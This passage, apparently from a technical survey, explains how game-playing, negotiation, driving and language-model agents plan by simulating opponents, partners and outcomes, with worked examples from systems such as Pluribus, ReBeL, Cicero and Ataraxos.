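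Even for an agent that meets all the conditions, "contains" means only that an experimenter could work out the transition probabilities from its behavior. The theorem doesn't show where in the network that information is, or whether the agent ever uses it to simulate an outcome before acting. A policy trained on the results of many searches could meet the conditions without running any rollouts itself.

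## Simulating opponents who are assumed to play well

In a game, the result of a move depends on how the opponent replies. A planner with no data about the opponent can still simulate it by assuming that it will choose the reply that is best for itself. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, that reply is the worst one for the planner.

### Minimax and self-play

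Suppose the planner can make move A or move B, and the rival can then reply in two ways. The first two columns of numbers show the planner's final scores.

| Move | First reply | Second reply | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −2 | −2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

*Minimax* chooses the move with the best worst case:

V = max over a of [ min over b of u(a, b) ]

Here a is the planner's move, b is the reply and u is the planner's score. The rule picks B, which earns at least 1 whatever the rival does. In a longer game, a program takes the maximum value at its own moves and the minimum at the rival's, and uses an estimated value where it stops searching. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, trace this kind of search back to a chess program that Alan Turing and David Champernowne wrote in 1948.

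Minimax's guarantee can mean a lower average result when the rival plays badly. If the rival finds its better reply with probability q, A is worth 8 − 10q on average and B is worth 3 − 2q. A is the better choice whenever q is below 0.625, but minimax still picks B.

Programs like AlphaZero model their opponents as copies of themselves. In AlphaZero's tree search, one network suggests moves for both sides, so the simulated opponent gets stronger as the program does. But the program prepares mainly for opponents that play the way it does. Brown and Sandholm (2019) note that programs trained by self-play beat top players of the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, but people learned to beat them after more practice. They suggest this may be because the training methods didn't guarantee an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

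In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy never loses on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the rules favor neither side or the players alternate sides. If the game has several equilibria and each player computes a different one, their policies still form an equilibrium. Researchers measure how far a policy falls short of equilibrium by its *exploitability*, which is its average loss to an opponent that plays the best possible replies to it.

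In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Against someone who always plays rock, this policy only breaks even, while always playing paper would win every round. In more complicated games, an equilibrium policy beats weak opponents because some of their mistakes lose even against it, but it wins by less than a policy that exploited those mistakes fully. Brown and Sandholm point out that an agent that switches to paper can lose to an opponent that switches to scissors. They also judged in 2019 that methods for exploiting particular opponents needed too much data outside small games.

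### Why ordinary look-ahead fails when information is hidden

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the loser gives the winner 1 point, or 2 if either player chose scissors. Player 1 moves first but keeps the move secret. At equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%, and every move is worth 0 points on average.

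Suppose player 1 looks one step ahead, as a chess program would, and uses the equilibrium value of each resulting position. The positions after rock, paper and scissors all have a value of 0, so every policy looks equally good, including always playing rock. But an opponent who notices that player 1 always plays rock can always play paper, which gives player 1 a value of −1.

Let r, p and s be the probabilities with which player 1 chooses rock, paper and scissors. Player 2's average winnings from each reply are:

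- Rock: 2s − p
- Paper: r − 2s
- Scissors: 2p − 2r

If player 1 chooses each move a third of the time, player 2 can play rock and win a third of a point per round. The position after player 1 secretly plays rock has no single value, because its value depends on player 2's reply, and player 2's best reply depends on how often player 1 plays each move. In chess, both players can see the board, so the best move from a position doesn't depend on how often they would have reached other positions.

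In poker, the value of calling a bet depends on the opponent's strategy. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and bets 1 chip into a pot of 2. Calling wins 3 chips against a weak hand and loses 1 against a strong one. If the opponent always bets with a strong hand and a third of the time with a weak one, a bet indicates a strong hand 75% of the time, and calling is worth 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0 chips on average. If the opponent bets with every hand, a bet indicates a strong hand only 50% of the time, and calling is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 chip on average.

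### Pluribus lets opponents change their plans

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm built for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, starts with a policy for the whole game called a *blueprint*. It learns this policy through self-play, using *counterfactual regret minimization*. After each simulated hand, the program reviews one player's decisions and calculates how much more each alternative would have earned. It adds the differences to a running total for each action, called the regret, and chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. For example, regrets of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of all the policies the program has used approaches an equilibrium.

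The blueprint is coarse because it treats similar hands as identical and considers only a few bet sizes, so after the first betting round Pluribus searches for a better policy for its current situation. Where the search stops, each player chooses one of four *continuation policies* for the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it that fold, call and raise more often, respectively. A player must make the same choice in all positions it can't tell apart. Otherwise, its choice could depend on cards it can't see.

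This repair also works in the modified rock-paper-scissors if player 2 can choose between always playing rock, always paper and always scissors. To avoid losing, player 1 must keep player 2's average winnings at or below zero for all three choices, so r ≤ 2s ≤ p ≤ r. This means r, 2s and p must be equal, which gives 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. The 2019 version of *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* explains that the opponents' choices help by keeping the search from being too optimistic.

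*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) measured how much this adds by testing three versions of an earlier two-player program, Modicum, against two former champion programs that don't search during play. The table gives Modicum's winnings per hand in thousandths of a big blind, a forced opening bet.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
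|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 | −11 |
| Search with one value per position | −10 | −1 |
| Search with several continuation policies | +6 | +11 |

Against Baby Tartanian8, ordinary search recovered most of the loss, but only the version with several continuation policies beat both opponents. Modicum's blueprint took 700 processor-core hours to compute, compared with about 2 million for Baby Tartanian8's policy, and Modicum ran on a four-core processor.

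Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25, after a statistical correction for luck. Facebook AI equated this to about $5 a hand, or $1,000 an hour, if each chip were worth a dollar. In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won by an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Computing the blueprint would have cost about $144 at cloud prices.

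Pluribus also has to avoid giving away its hand. If it bet only with the best possible cards, its opponents would learn to fold whenever it bet. It therefore works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, balances those choices, and then plays the one for its actual hand.

### ReBeL searches over shared beliefs

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues built a system called ReBeL that makes the players' beliefs part of the state. They explain this with a simple card game in which each player has one private card and can fold, call or raise. They then change the game so that the players can't see their own cards, but a referee can. On each turn, a player announces the probability of each action for every card it might have, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the card the player actually has.

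Everyone can then update the probability of each card in the same way. The referee game is strategically identical to the original, but neither player knows anything the other doesn't. Its state, called a *public belief state*, consists of the public events so far and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player's possible cards. A public belief state has a single equilibrium value, unlike an ordinary position in a game with hidden information.

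ReBeL uses self-play to train a network to estimate these values. During a search, it repeatedly adjusts both players' policies by regret minimization. Each adjustment changes the beliefs at the points where the search stops, so the network has to evaluate them again. The results of the search become training data, much as in AlphaZero.

In a real match, a player doesn't know its opponent's policy, and relying on a guess can be dangerous. Suppose that in the modified rock-paper-scissors, player 2 computes a slightly inexact policy for player 1 of 40.01% rock, 39.99% paper and 20% scissors. Always playing paper is then a best reply, but if player 1 expects this, it can play scissors and win 2 points every time. To avoid this, ReBeL stops at a random round of its search and takes its beliefs from the policies in that round. It may still play one move with certainty after a single search, but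 its move probabilities are right on average over many searches. Brown and colleagues prove that with accurate enough values and enough rounds, this approximates an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game.

In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, ReBeL beat the professional Dong Kim by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69. It beat Slumbot by 45 thousandths and Baby Tartanian8 by 9, and never took more than five seconds for a decision. Self-play was essential to training. In a smaller poker game, a value network trained on randomly generated beliefs learned nothing useful.

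### Student of Games handles both kinds of game

*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) combined the two traditions in one algorithm. Its search alternates between improving the policies in the current tree and expanding the tree. It improves the policies by regret minimization, using a network to value belief states at the tree's edge. It then adds new positions where the current policies and estimated values suggest that searching further would help. In chess and Go, it adds one promising move at a time because a single good move is enough. In games with hidden information, it adds all the available actions because the best policy may have to mix several.

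Student of Games beat Slumbot by 7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, a smaller margin than ReBeL's. In Scotland Yard, a game in which detectives chase a player whose location is usually hidden, it won 55% of its games against the best earlier program. It used 400 simulations per search, compared with 10 million for that program.

In chess, increasing Student of Games' search from 8,000 to 60,000 simulations raised its rating by 152 Elo points and put it ahead of Stockfish running on four threads with one second per move. But AlphaZero was still 172 points stronger with the same number of simulations. The gap was much larger in Go, where Student of Games won only 2 of 400 games against a version of AlphaZero that used half as many simulations. Schmid and colleagues suspect that regret minimization is less efficient than AlphaZero's search in games where no information is hidden.

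### When there is too much to enumerate

ReBeL and Student of Games need a probability for everything each player might privately know. This is practical in Texas hold'em, where a player can have any of 1,326 hands, but not in Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Each player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways.

Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board, has a similar problem. Players may need to consider what the opponent thinks they think, and these chains of reasoning can involve 10¹⁸ positions. Zhang and Sandholm's program Obscuro samples at most a few hundred of the positions that fit what it has seen. It drops from its saved search tree any position that both players have ruled out and know the other has ruled out, then computes an approximate equilibrium for the rest. This shortcut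 isn't always sound in theory, but Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the best earlier program and is the first superhuman player of the game.

Ataraxos, which Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, introduced, is the first superhuman Stratego player. One of its networks chooses moves and estimates who will win, and another predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it does the following:

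1. Draw possible arrangements of the hidden pieces from the belief network.
2. Try each candidate move in these arrangements, and continue for up to 40 moves in total with the move network playing both sides.
3. Average the network's estimates of the final positions to get a value q(a) for each candidate move.
4. Shift the network's probabilities toward the moves with higher values, and draw a move from the result.

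Leaving out a weaker second penalty, the last step sets

π(a) ∝ π_net(a) × exp( q(a) / 0.02 )

and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the network gives two moves equal probability and the search values one of them 0.02 higher, their new probabilities are 73% and 27%. This is one more step of the same kind of update that trained the network, applied only to the current decision.

The search took about 1.26 seconds per move and raised Ataraxos's rating from 2,095 to 2,218, which corresponds to scoring about 67% against the network alone. Looking 10 moves ahead instead of 40 gave a rating of 2,189. Keeping the search close to π_net mattered far more. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty for moving away from it, the rating fell to 1,733, well below the network's 2,095 without search. The search had learned to beat the move network's particular patterns of play, which other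 opponents don't share. This is another case of model exploitation, but the faulty prediction is about the opponent instead of the physical world.

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1, even though Niemeijer could look for weaknesses, knowing that it wouldn't adapt to him. In demonstration games at the 2025 world championship, it won 38 and lost 2. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash, an earlier DeepMind program that hadn't reached the level of the top players, cost $3 million to $4.5 million.

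Most of Ataraxos's strength came from its network. In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per player, the network alone beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. With search, it won a second series by 31 to 14, with 5 draws, although he had been able to study its style over the first 50 games. Self-play without search can also be enough to beat top players. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a policy for a real-time strategy game with hidden information in seven days on four graphics cards. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

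### More players, and players with shared interests

With three or more players, an equilibrium policy no longer protects the player who uses it, partly because one player's mistake can benefit a second player at the expense of a third. The policy can also do badly when other players follow a different equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm give the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players choose points on a ring at the same time and try to be far from each other. With three players, any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, such as 0°, 120° and 240°, or 60°, 180° and 300°. If the second player chooses 180° from the second arrangement while the others follow the first, the second and third players end up only 60° apart.

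Equilibria are also hard to compute in these games, and regret minimization isn't certain to find one. Pluribus isn't guaranteed to find one in six-player poker, so the evidence for its method comes from its results. Poker may suit the method better than other games do, and Pluribus's success doesn't show that the method would work where players can gain by forming alliances.

Minimax makes even less sense when the players have shared interests. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and can pass each other only if both keep left or both keep right. A minimax planner assumes that the other robot will block it whichever side it picks, so both options look worthless. The planner still can't choose a side if it instead assumes that the other robot will do what is best for itself, because the robots are in equilibrium whether both keep left or both keep right.

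When two robots must pass each other, self-play can settle on one side, but a partner trained separately may have settled on the other. Ataraxos set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with a perfect score in 77.5% of two-player games when both players searched. But its partners were trained by the same process, so this result doesn't show how well it would play with a partner trained separately. To get past an unfamiliar robot, the planner needs evidence of which side that robot usually takes.

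## Simulating other agents from how they actually behave

A robot that has to get past another robot needs an *opponent model*, which predicts the other agent's actions. Researchers use the term even when the other agent is a partner. In the simplest case, the planner already knows its partner's policy because the two agreed on it in advance.

### Searching with a known partner

In the card game Hanabi, two to five players work together to build five colored stacks, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on limited hints and on what they infer from each other's moves. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) describes two separate tasks, playing with partners who can agree on conventions beforehand and playing with strangers after only a few games together.

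SPARTA, a search method for the first kind of play, starts from a blueprint, as Pluribus does, but one that all the players have agreed on. In its simpler version, one player searches before each move while the others follow the blueprint:

1. Work out which hands the searching player could have, giving less weight to those with which the partner would probably have acted differently.
2. For each legal action, sample hands from this belief and play out the rest of the game, with everyone following the blueprint.
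3. Take the action with the highest average score.

The partner follows the blueprint, so the rollouts predict its moves correctly, and the blueprint's own action is always among the options. Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2020) prove in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* that the search therefore does at least as well as the blueprint, up to a bounded approximation error.

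If the partner also searched, its moves would no longer follow the blueprint and the first player would draw wrong conclusions from them. In the second version of SPARTA, all players therefore run the same search on the information they share, so each can work out what the others would do with any hand. They go back to the blueprint when this takes too much computation.

With two players, a strong blueprint averages 24.23 points. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that the score rises to 24.57 when one player searches and 24.61 when both do. Search by both players halves the points lost. The best score before SPARTA was 24.08. A single-player search takes about 4 seconds per move.

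The method can fail with a partner who doesn't follow the blueprint. Suppose a card is equally likely to be playable or not, and a partner following the blueprint hints at it 90% of the time if it is playable and 10% if it isn't. After a hint, the player believes that the card is playable with probability 0.9. If playing a good card gains 1 point and playing a bad one loses 2, playing it seems to gain 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points on average. But if the partner hints at random, the true probability is still 0.5, and playing the card loses 0.5 points on average. More search doesn't help, because every simulation starts from the same wrong belief.

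### "I think that you think"

When the other agent's policy is unknown, the planner has to infer it from behavior. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two difficulties. The other agent may be learning too, so its past behavior may come from policies it no longer uses. It may also be modeling the planner, which then has to predict what the other agent predicts the planner will do, and so on without end.

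*Level-k reasoning* stops this regress at a fixed depth. A level-0 agent follows some simple rule, a level-1 agent responds as well as it can to level 0, and a level-2 agent responds to level 1. Suppose everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Level-0 players pick at random and average 50, so level 1 picks 33, level 2 picks 22 and level 3 picks 15. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. In experiments that the economist Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, people's first guesses averaged about 37, which makes 24 or 25 the best guess, close to level 2's pick. Level 4, which picks 10, does worse than level 1, so reasoning more deeply than the other players can lead to a worse guess.

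A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state. An *interactive POMDP* adds models of the other agents to the hidden state, so the planner can account for its uncertainty about what kind of agents they are. Those models can include beliefs about the planner, so models can be nested inside one another, down to a level where agents treat everyone else as part of the environment.

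In the corridor, a robot's planner might consider two models of the other robot equally likely. In the first, the other robot moves left 90% of the time, and in the second, it moves right 90% of the time. After seeing the other robot move left once, the planner gives the first model a probability of 0.9, and predicts another move to the left with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The computation grows quickly with the number of levels. If each agent considers three models of the other at each of four levels, the planner has 3⁴ = 81 chains of models to evaluate.

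Agents can also share their code so that they don't have to infer each other's behavior. Lin and colleagues had a language model read the other agent's policy as a program, write a program that responds to it, and improve that program using the results of play. This method solved several small coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together. The agents must share their code and have policies a language model can read, which rules out people and most neural networks.

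### Cicero and human-like prediction

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Promises are not binding, so each player needs to predict which ones the others will keep. Cicero, which Meta introduced in the journal *Science* in 2022, was the first program to play the full game at a human level.

Cicero's opponent model combines what people usually do with what would benefit them. A network trained on human games gives a prior probability for each action, and the planner estimates the action's value Q to the player taking it. The predicted policy is

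π(a) ∝ prior(a) × exp( Q(a) / λ )

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the policy that maximizes average value minus λ times its KL distance from the human prior.

Suppose people in a neighbor's position keep the peace 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, and the neighbor values peace at 0 and an attack at 1. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.9 for peace and 0.1 × e = 0.27 for attacking, so the predicted chance of an attack is 23%. With λ = 0.2, the weight for attacking rises to 0.1 × e⁵ = 14.8, and the predicted chance rises to 94%. A very large λ reproduces the human prior, and a λ near zero predicts that the neighbor will always take the most valuable action.

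Ataraxos, the Stratego program, uses a formula of the same form, but its prior comes from self-play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) introduced the version with a human prior, called piKL. In Diplomacy without messages, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation and played much better. The same paper added piKL to SPARTA for Hanabi, where the prediction results were similar and self-play performance improved greatly. Neither result measures how well the Hanabi agent would play with a human partner.

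Cicero uses piKL to choose both its moves and its messages:

1. Predict every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far, using the network trained on human games.
2. Adjust these predictions with the formula. The value of each player's action depends on what the others do, so repeat the adjustment many times.
3. Choose moves that do well against the predictions, with a smaller λ, so that Cicero's own choice depends more on value.
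4. Write messages that fit those moves and the moves it wants from the recipient, and filter out messages that are nonsensical or would harm its position.

The second step also makes Cicero harder to manipulate. A network that only imitates people may learn that when a player writes "thanks for agreeing to leave Paris," the recipient usually leaves. An opponent could exploit this by thanking Cicero for an agreement Cicero never made. This trick is less likely to work because the second step accounts for the value of the move.

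Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%; an equal share among seven players would be 14.3%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Turns were short, with five minutes for negotiation, and the players didn't know that one of them was a program. The results don't show how much planning contributed compared with the language model.

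Earlier work shows more directly why the human prior matters. In 2021, Meta researchers trained a Diplomacy agent called DORA by self-play, without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version of the game, but in the seven-player version it learned a way of playing that was incompatible with agents trained on human games, and it did poorly among them. A later agent, Diplodocus, also trained by self-play but used piKL to stay close to human play. In 200 games without messages against 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than anyone who played more than two games.

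In a simple bargaining game, one player proposes how to split $10, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A proposer trained by self-play can learn to offer one cent, because a responder that cares only about money gains by accepting. People often refuse offers below about $2, so this proposer would usually get nothing from them.

### Playing out a negotiation

Cicero needed a large archive of human games, but a negotiator that deals with the same opponent repeatedly can learn from their previous rounds instead. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models in two games.

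In the first game, a seller with a cost of $43 bargains with a buyer who can pay up to $63. Each side's reward is its share of the $20 difference, and neither knows the other's limit. In the second, each player has plenty of a resource that the other values more. Trading one unit for one unit gains each side 2 points, but the players still have to agree on a rate.

Liu and colleagues found that language models didn't learn much from history alone. They had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash play the buyer-seller game for 20 rounds, gave them the record of earlier rounds, and asked them to reflect on it and improve. For most of the 49 pairings of negotiating styles, the average reward in the last five rounds was about the same as in the first five. None of the seven styles, which included pretending to be desperate and repaying the opponent in kind, was best against every opponent.

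The proposed method is based on *fictitious play*, in which an agent counts how often the opponent has chosen each action and picks the best response to those frequencies. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors has played rock six times, paper three times and scissors once, paper earns 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 per round on average, and the other two moves lose. Counting doesn't work in a negotiation, because people and language models rarely send exactly the same message twice. The method instead does the following at each turn:

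1. Come up with five negotiating strategies and write an offer for each.
2. Have a second language model read the earlier rounds, summarize how the opponent behaves, and play the opponent's part.
3. Continue the negotiation to its end after each offer, with the first model playing its own side.
4. Send the offer that led to the highest simulated reward.

When the second model is unsure how the opponent would respond, it is instructed to assume the response that favors the planner. Like Dyna-Q+'s bonus for untried actions, this encourages the agent to test offers, and the real response then corrects the prediction. This makes sense when more rounds follow, but in a single negotiation the agent would have no chance to use what it learned.

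Liu and colleagues tested the method with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, having each model play both roles in each game. It produced the largest gain of any method in 11 of the 12 combinations. The table shows the gains in points of reward over the same model without the method, averaged across the three models and both roles.

| Method | Buyer-seller game | Resource exchange |
|---|---|---|
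| Rate five offers without simulating | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| Imagine both sides within one response | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Simulate the opponent, without brainstorming strategies | 2.0 | 11.7 |
| Simulate the opponent, with brainstorming | 9.0 | 15.1 |

Simulation with a separate opponent model did much better than asking one model to imagine the whole conversation. But in the buyer-seller game, when the offers weren't based on different strategies, simulating the responses to them did worse than rating the offers without simulation. Predicting the response to each offer helps little when the offers are all similar. Some gains were also small compared with their uncertainty, such as 2.8 ± 2.1 for Claude as the seller.

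The opponent model got better at identifying the best offer with more rounds. The method also helped both sides in the resource exchange, where total gains were highest when both agents used it. But all the opponents were language models, and people may be harder to imitate from a few rounds of text.

Liu and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an inaccurate opponent model can distort a plan's predicted value. If the final reward lies between 0 and 1, the predicted value is off by at most the sum of the model's total variation errors over the opponent's remaining turns. With five turns and an error of 0.02 in each, that is at most 0.1. An agent that picks the plan with the highest predicted value could then end up with a plan worth up to 0.2 less than the best one, if it overrates the chosen plan by 0.1 and underrates the best by 0.1.

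### Driving among other road users

Drivers respond to each other constantly, but many self-driving systems forecast where everyone else will go and then plan a path around those forecasts, which don't change with the car's own plan. Suppose drivers in the next lane let a car merge 30% of the time overall, but 80% of the time once it signals and edges over. A successful merge is worth 1 and an abandoned one is worth −1. If the forecast ignores the car's plan, trying to merge is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the car stays in its lane. If the forecast takes the plan into account, trying is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the car tries to merge.

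A similar problem can stop a robot in a crowd. If each of ten pedestrians independently has a 20% chance of stepping into a given path, the chance that the path stays clear is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. When every path looks that risky, the robot stands still. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the *freezing robot problem* in 2010 and argued that more precise forecasts for each person wouldn't solve it, because people get through crowds by making room for each other. Trautman and colleagues later did 488 runs in a university cafeteria, where a planner that didn't predict this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that did.

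When forecasts of other drivers depend on the car's own plan, a planner can choose a risky move because its model wrongly predicts that another driver will brake. This is a form of model exploitation that puts the other driver at risk. Training on recorded driving makes the mistake more likely. People tend to merge after the other driver has already slowed down, so the recordings contain many successful merges in which the merging car did little to cause the slowing. In 2022, Chen Tang, Wei Zhan and Masayoshi Tomizuka warned that planners trained on such data become overconfident about their influence on others. The planner needs to predict what would happen if it merged, which can differ from what usually happened when people merged in the recordings.

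The best-known comparison of driving planners uses nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving. In 2023, Daniel Dauner and colleagues introduced a planner for it called PDM-Closed, which has no learned parts. It combines five target speeds with three positions across the lane, simulates the resulting 15 paths for four seconds, and scores each for collisions, progress and comfort. In the simulation, all other road users keep their current speed and direction.

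PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 when the simulated traffic reacted to the car, while the fully learned planners in the comparison scored at most 72. On an open-loop test, which measures how closely a planner matches the human driver's path, PDM-Closed scored 42 and the best learned planner scored 86. How closely a planner matched the human's path was therefore a poor guide to how well it drove in the simulator.

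This result supports simulating and scoring candidate paths, but it provides little evidence about how much it helps to predict other drivers' responses. The reacting cars in nuPlan follow a simple rule for keeping their distance from the vehicle ahead. They don't negotiate a merge or make room in the next lane, so a planner can ignore their reactions and perform nearly as well.

Learned planners had caught up on this benchmark by 2025. Diffusion Planner, which generates the car's path together with forecasts for its neighbors, scored about 83 in reactive traffic. Adding a rule-based step that adjusts and scores its paths raised this to about 93, so the best version still checked candidate paths before acting. CarPlanner, trained by reinforcement learning, also outperformed earlier learned and rule-based planners.

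Apple's Gigaflow, also from 2025, trained a driving policy entirely by self-play over 1.6 billion kilometers of simulated driving. The policy beat the previous best results on three benchmarks, including nuPlan, without training on human data. This seems to contradict the evidence from Diplomacy, probably in part because road layouts and the need to avoid collisions leave less room for incompatible conventions. Gigaflow also trained with simulated drivers ranging from cautious to aggressive. But the benchmarks are simulations in which other vehicles follow recordings or simple rules, so they don't test how real drivers would respond to the policy.

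### When an opponent model helps

In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, a conference paper released in October 2026, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) measured how much an opponent model helps under different conditions. Two agents race to collect food on an 11×11 grid, and each sees only the squares near it. The opponent model produces a map of the rival's likely destinations. A model-free agent receives this map as an extra input, so it uses the prediction without simulating any outcomes.

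The table shows how many more pieces of food the agent collected with the opponent model than without it. These results come from a map with seven scattered pieces of food, using the more reliable of two training methods. The agents could see two squares away in thick fog and five in thin fog.

| Rival | Thick fog | Thin fog |
|---|---|---|
| Goes for the nearest food (used in training) | +0.64 ± 0.20 | +0.41 ± 0.07 |
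| Goes for random food (new to the agent) | +0.31 ± 0.31 | +0.52 ± 0.10 |
| Goes for food near the agent, to block it | +0.12 ± 0.39 | +0.02 ± 0.09 |

The model helped against rivals that were pursuing their own targets. It added almost nothing against the blocker, whose movements depend on where the agent is going, because the agent already has that information. It also helped little on a map where the food was close together, provided that the agent without the model had trained successfully. If the agent loses one piece there, another is nearby, so predicting the rival's target rarely changes the best move.

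With a less reliable training method, the agent without the opponent model often learned badly, and the model's advantage reached 1.5 pieces of food. Much of that advantage remained when Petran and Edelkamp blanked out the map of destinations after training, so the opponent model apparently made learning more stable, whether or not the agent later used the model's predictions. They ran only three training runs per setting. The agent without the model also had no comparable record of past observations, so some of the benefit may come from memory.

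What an opponent model should predict also depends on the task. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in rock-paper-scissors only the opponent's next move matters, while in chess a player needs to anticipate positions several moves ahead. Their system learns to predict the opponent's actions, the opponent's observations, future states and the agent's own future rewards, and learns how much weight to give each prediction. Across several games, it matched or outperformed earlier methods that always predict the same thing. In some games, predicting the agent's own rewards was more useful than predicting actions or states. Value equivalence applies the same idea to world models.

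### Adding beliefs and intentions to a world model

A person's next action depends on their beliefs, which may be false. If someone moves a woman's mug from the table to a cabinet while she is looking away, she will look for it on the table. A world model that tracks only objects could predict that she will go to the cabinet. *Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) proposes adding beliefs, goals, emotions and social norms to the state, so that the model predicts how an action changes them as well as the physical scene.

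The MENTIS system uses a language model without extra training. It first describes the physical scene and everyone's state of mind, then works out what the person it is simulating can see and know. For each possible action, it predicts the next physical and mental state. It then scores each action on how well it fits the person's beliefs and goals, whether it is physically possible and whether it is socially appropriate.

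Fei and Zhao tested eight OpenAI and Anthropic models on 448 scenes in text, pictures or video. The models had to pick a person's most likely next action from six options. The table gives average F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 63.3 |
| Reason before answering | 74.6 |
| Reason six times and take a majority vote | 77.9 |
| Describe the physical and mental state, then answer | 82.6 |
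| Full MENTIS, with simulated outcomes | 87.9 |
| MENTIS without mental states | 75.8 |
| People | 98.5 |

Simulating the outcomes of the six actions raised the models' scores by 5.3 points over carefully describing the situation alone. MENTIS improved on direct answers most in scenes about relationships between people, by 26.4 points for the strongest model, and least in scenes about objects, by 14.0.

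The drop to 75.8 without mental states shows that information about people's beliefs matters, but not that a model has to represent it separately. That version scored lower than a majority vote among ordinary answers, probably because it couldn't use information about beliefs that a language model would normally take from the story. Another reason for caution is that Fei and Zhao wrote the reference descriptions in the same format that MENTIS uses.

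Predicting what happens next was the hardest step. When Fei and Zhao replaced the strongest model's predicted outcomes with human-checked ones, its score rose by 3.5 points, from 90.7 to 94.2. Correcting its description of the current situation raised the score by 2.8 points, and correcting any other single step raised it by less. MENTIS treats each scene separately, whereas *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a model that carries a person's mental state from one event to the next, so that an insult in one scene can affect a decision in a later one.

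## Language-model agents that simulate outcomes before acting

A language model can act as a world model with little or no extra training, because the text it has learned from describes what usually happens when someone clicks "Add to cart" or unlocks a door. It reads a description of the situation and an action, then writes a description of the result. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, call such a predictor a *text world model*. Agents that plan with one usually repeat this loop:

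1. *Propose.* The language model that controls the agent suggests K actions.
2. *Simulate.* The same model or another one describes the likely result of each action.
3. *Score.* A language model rates how much each result would help with the task.
4. *Act.* The agent carries out the action with the best score, observes what really happens and starts again.

This is model predictive control with text in place of numbers. The negotiation agents that simulated how an opponent would respond to each offer used the same loop.

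*Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner that simulates the outcomes of possible actions before choosing one. The agent had to buy products that fit a description in WebShop, a simulated store. Over 200 tasks, simulating outcomes raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B from 14.5% to 24.0% and that of GPT-4o from 19.0% to 26.0%. An agent that acts directly calls its model once per step, while the planner needs K + 2 calls: one to propose actions, K to simulate them and one to choose. With K = 5, that is 7 calls per step. The comparison doesn't show whether the agents could have gained as much by using the extra calls another way, such as voting among several answers.

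### Shopping for a disk

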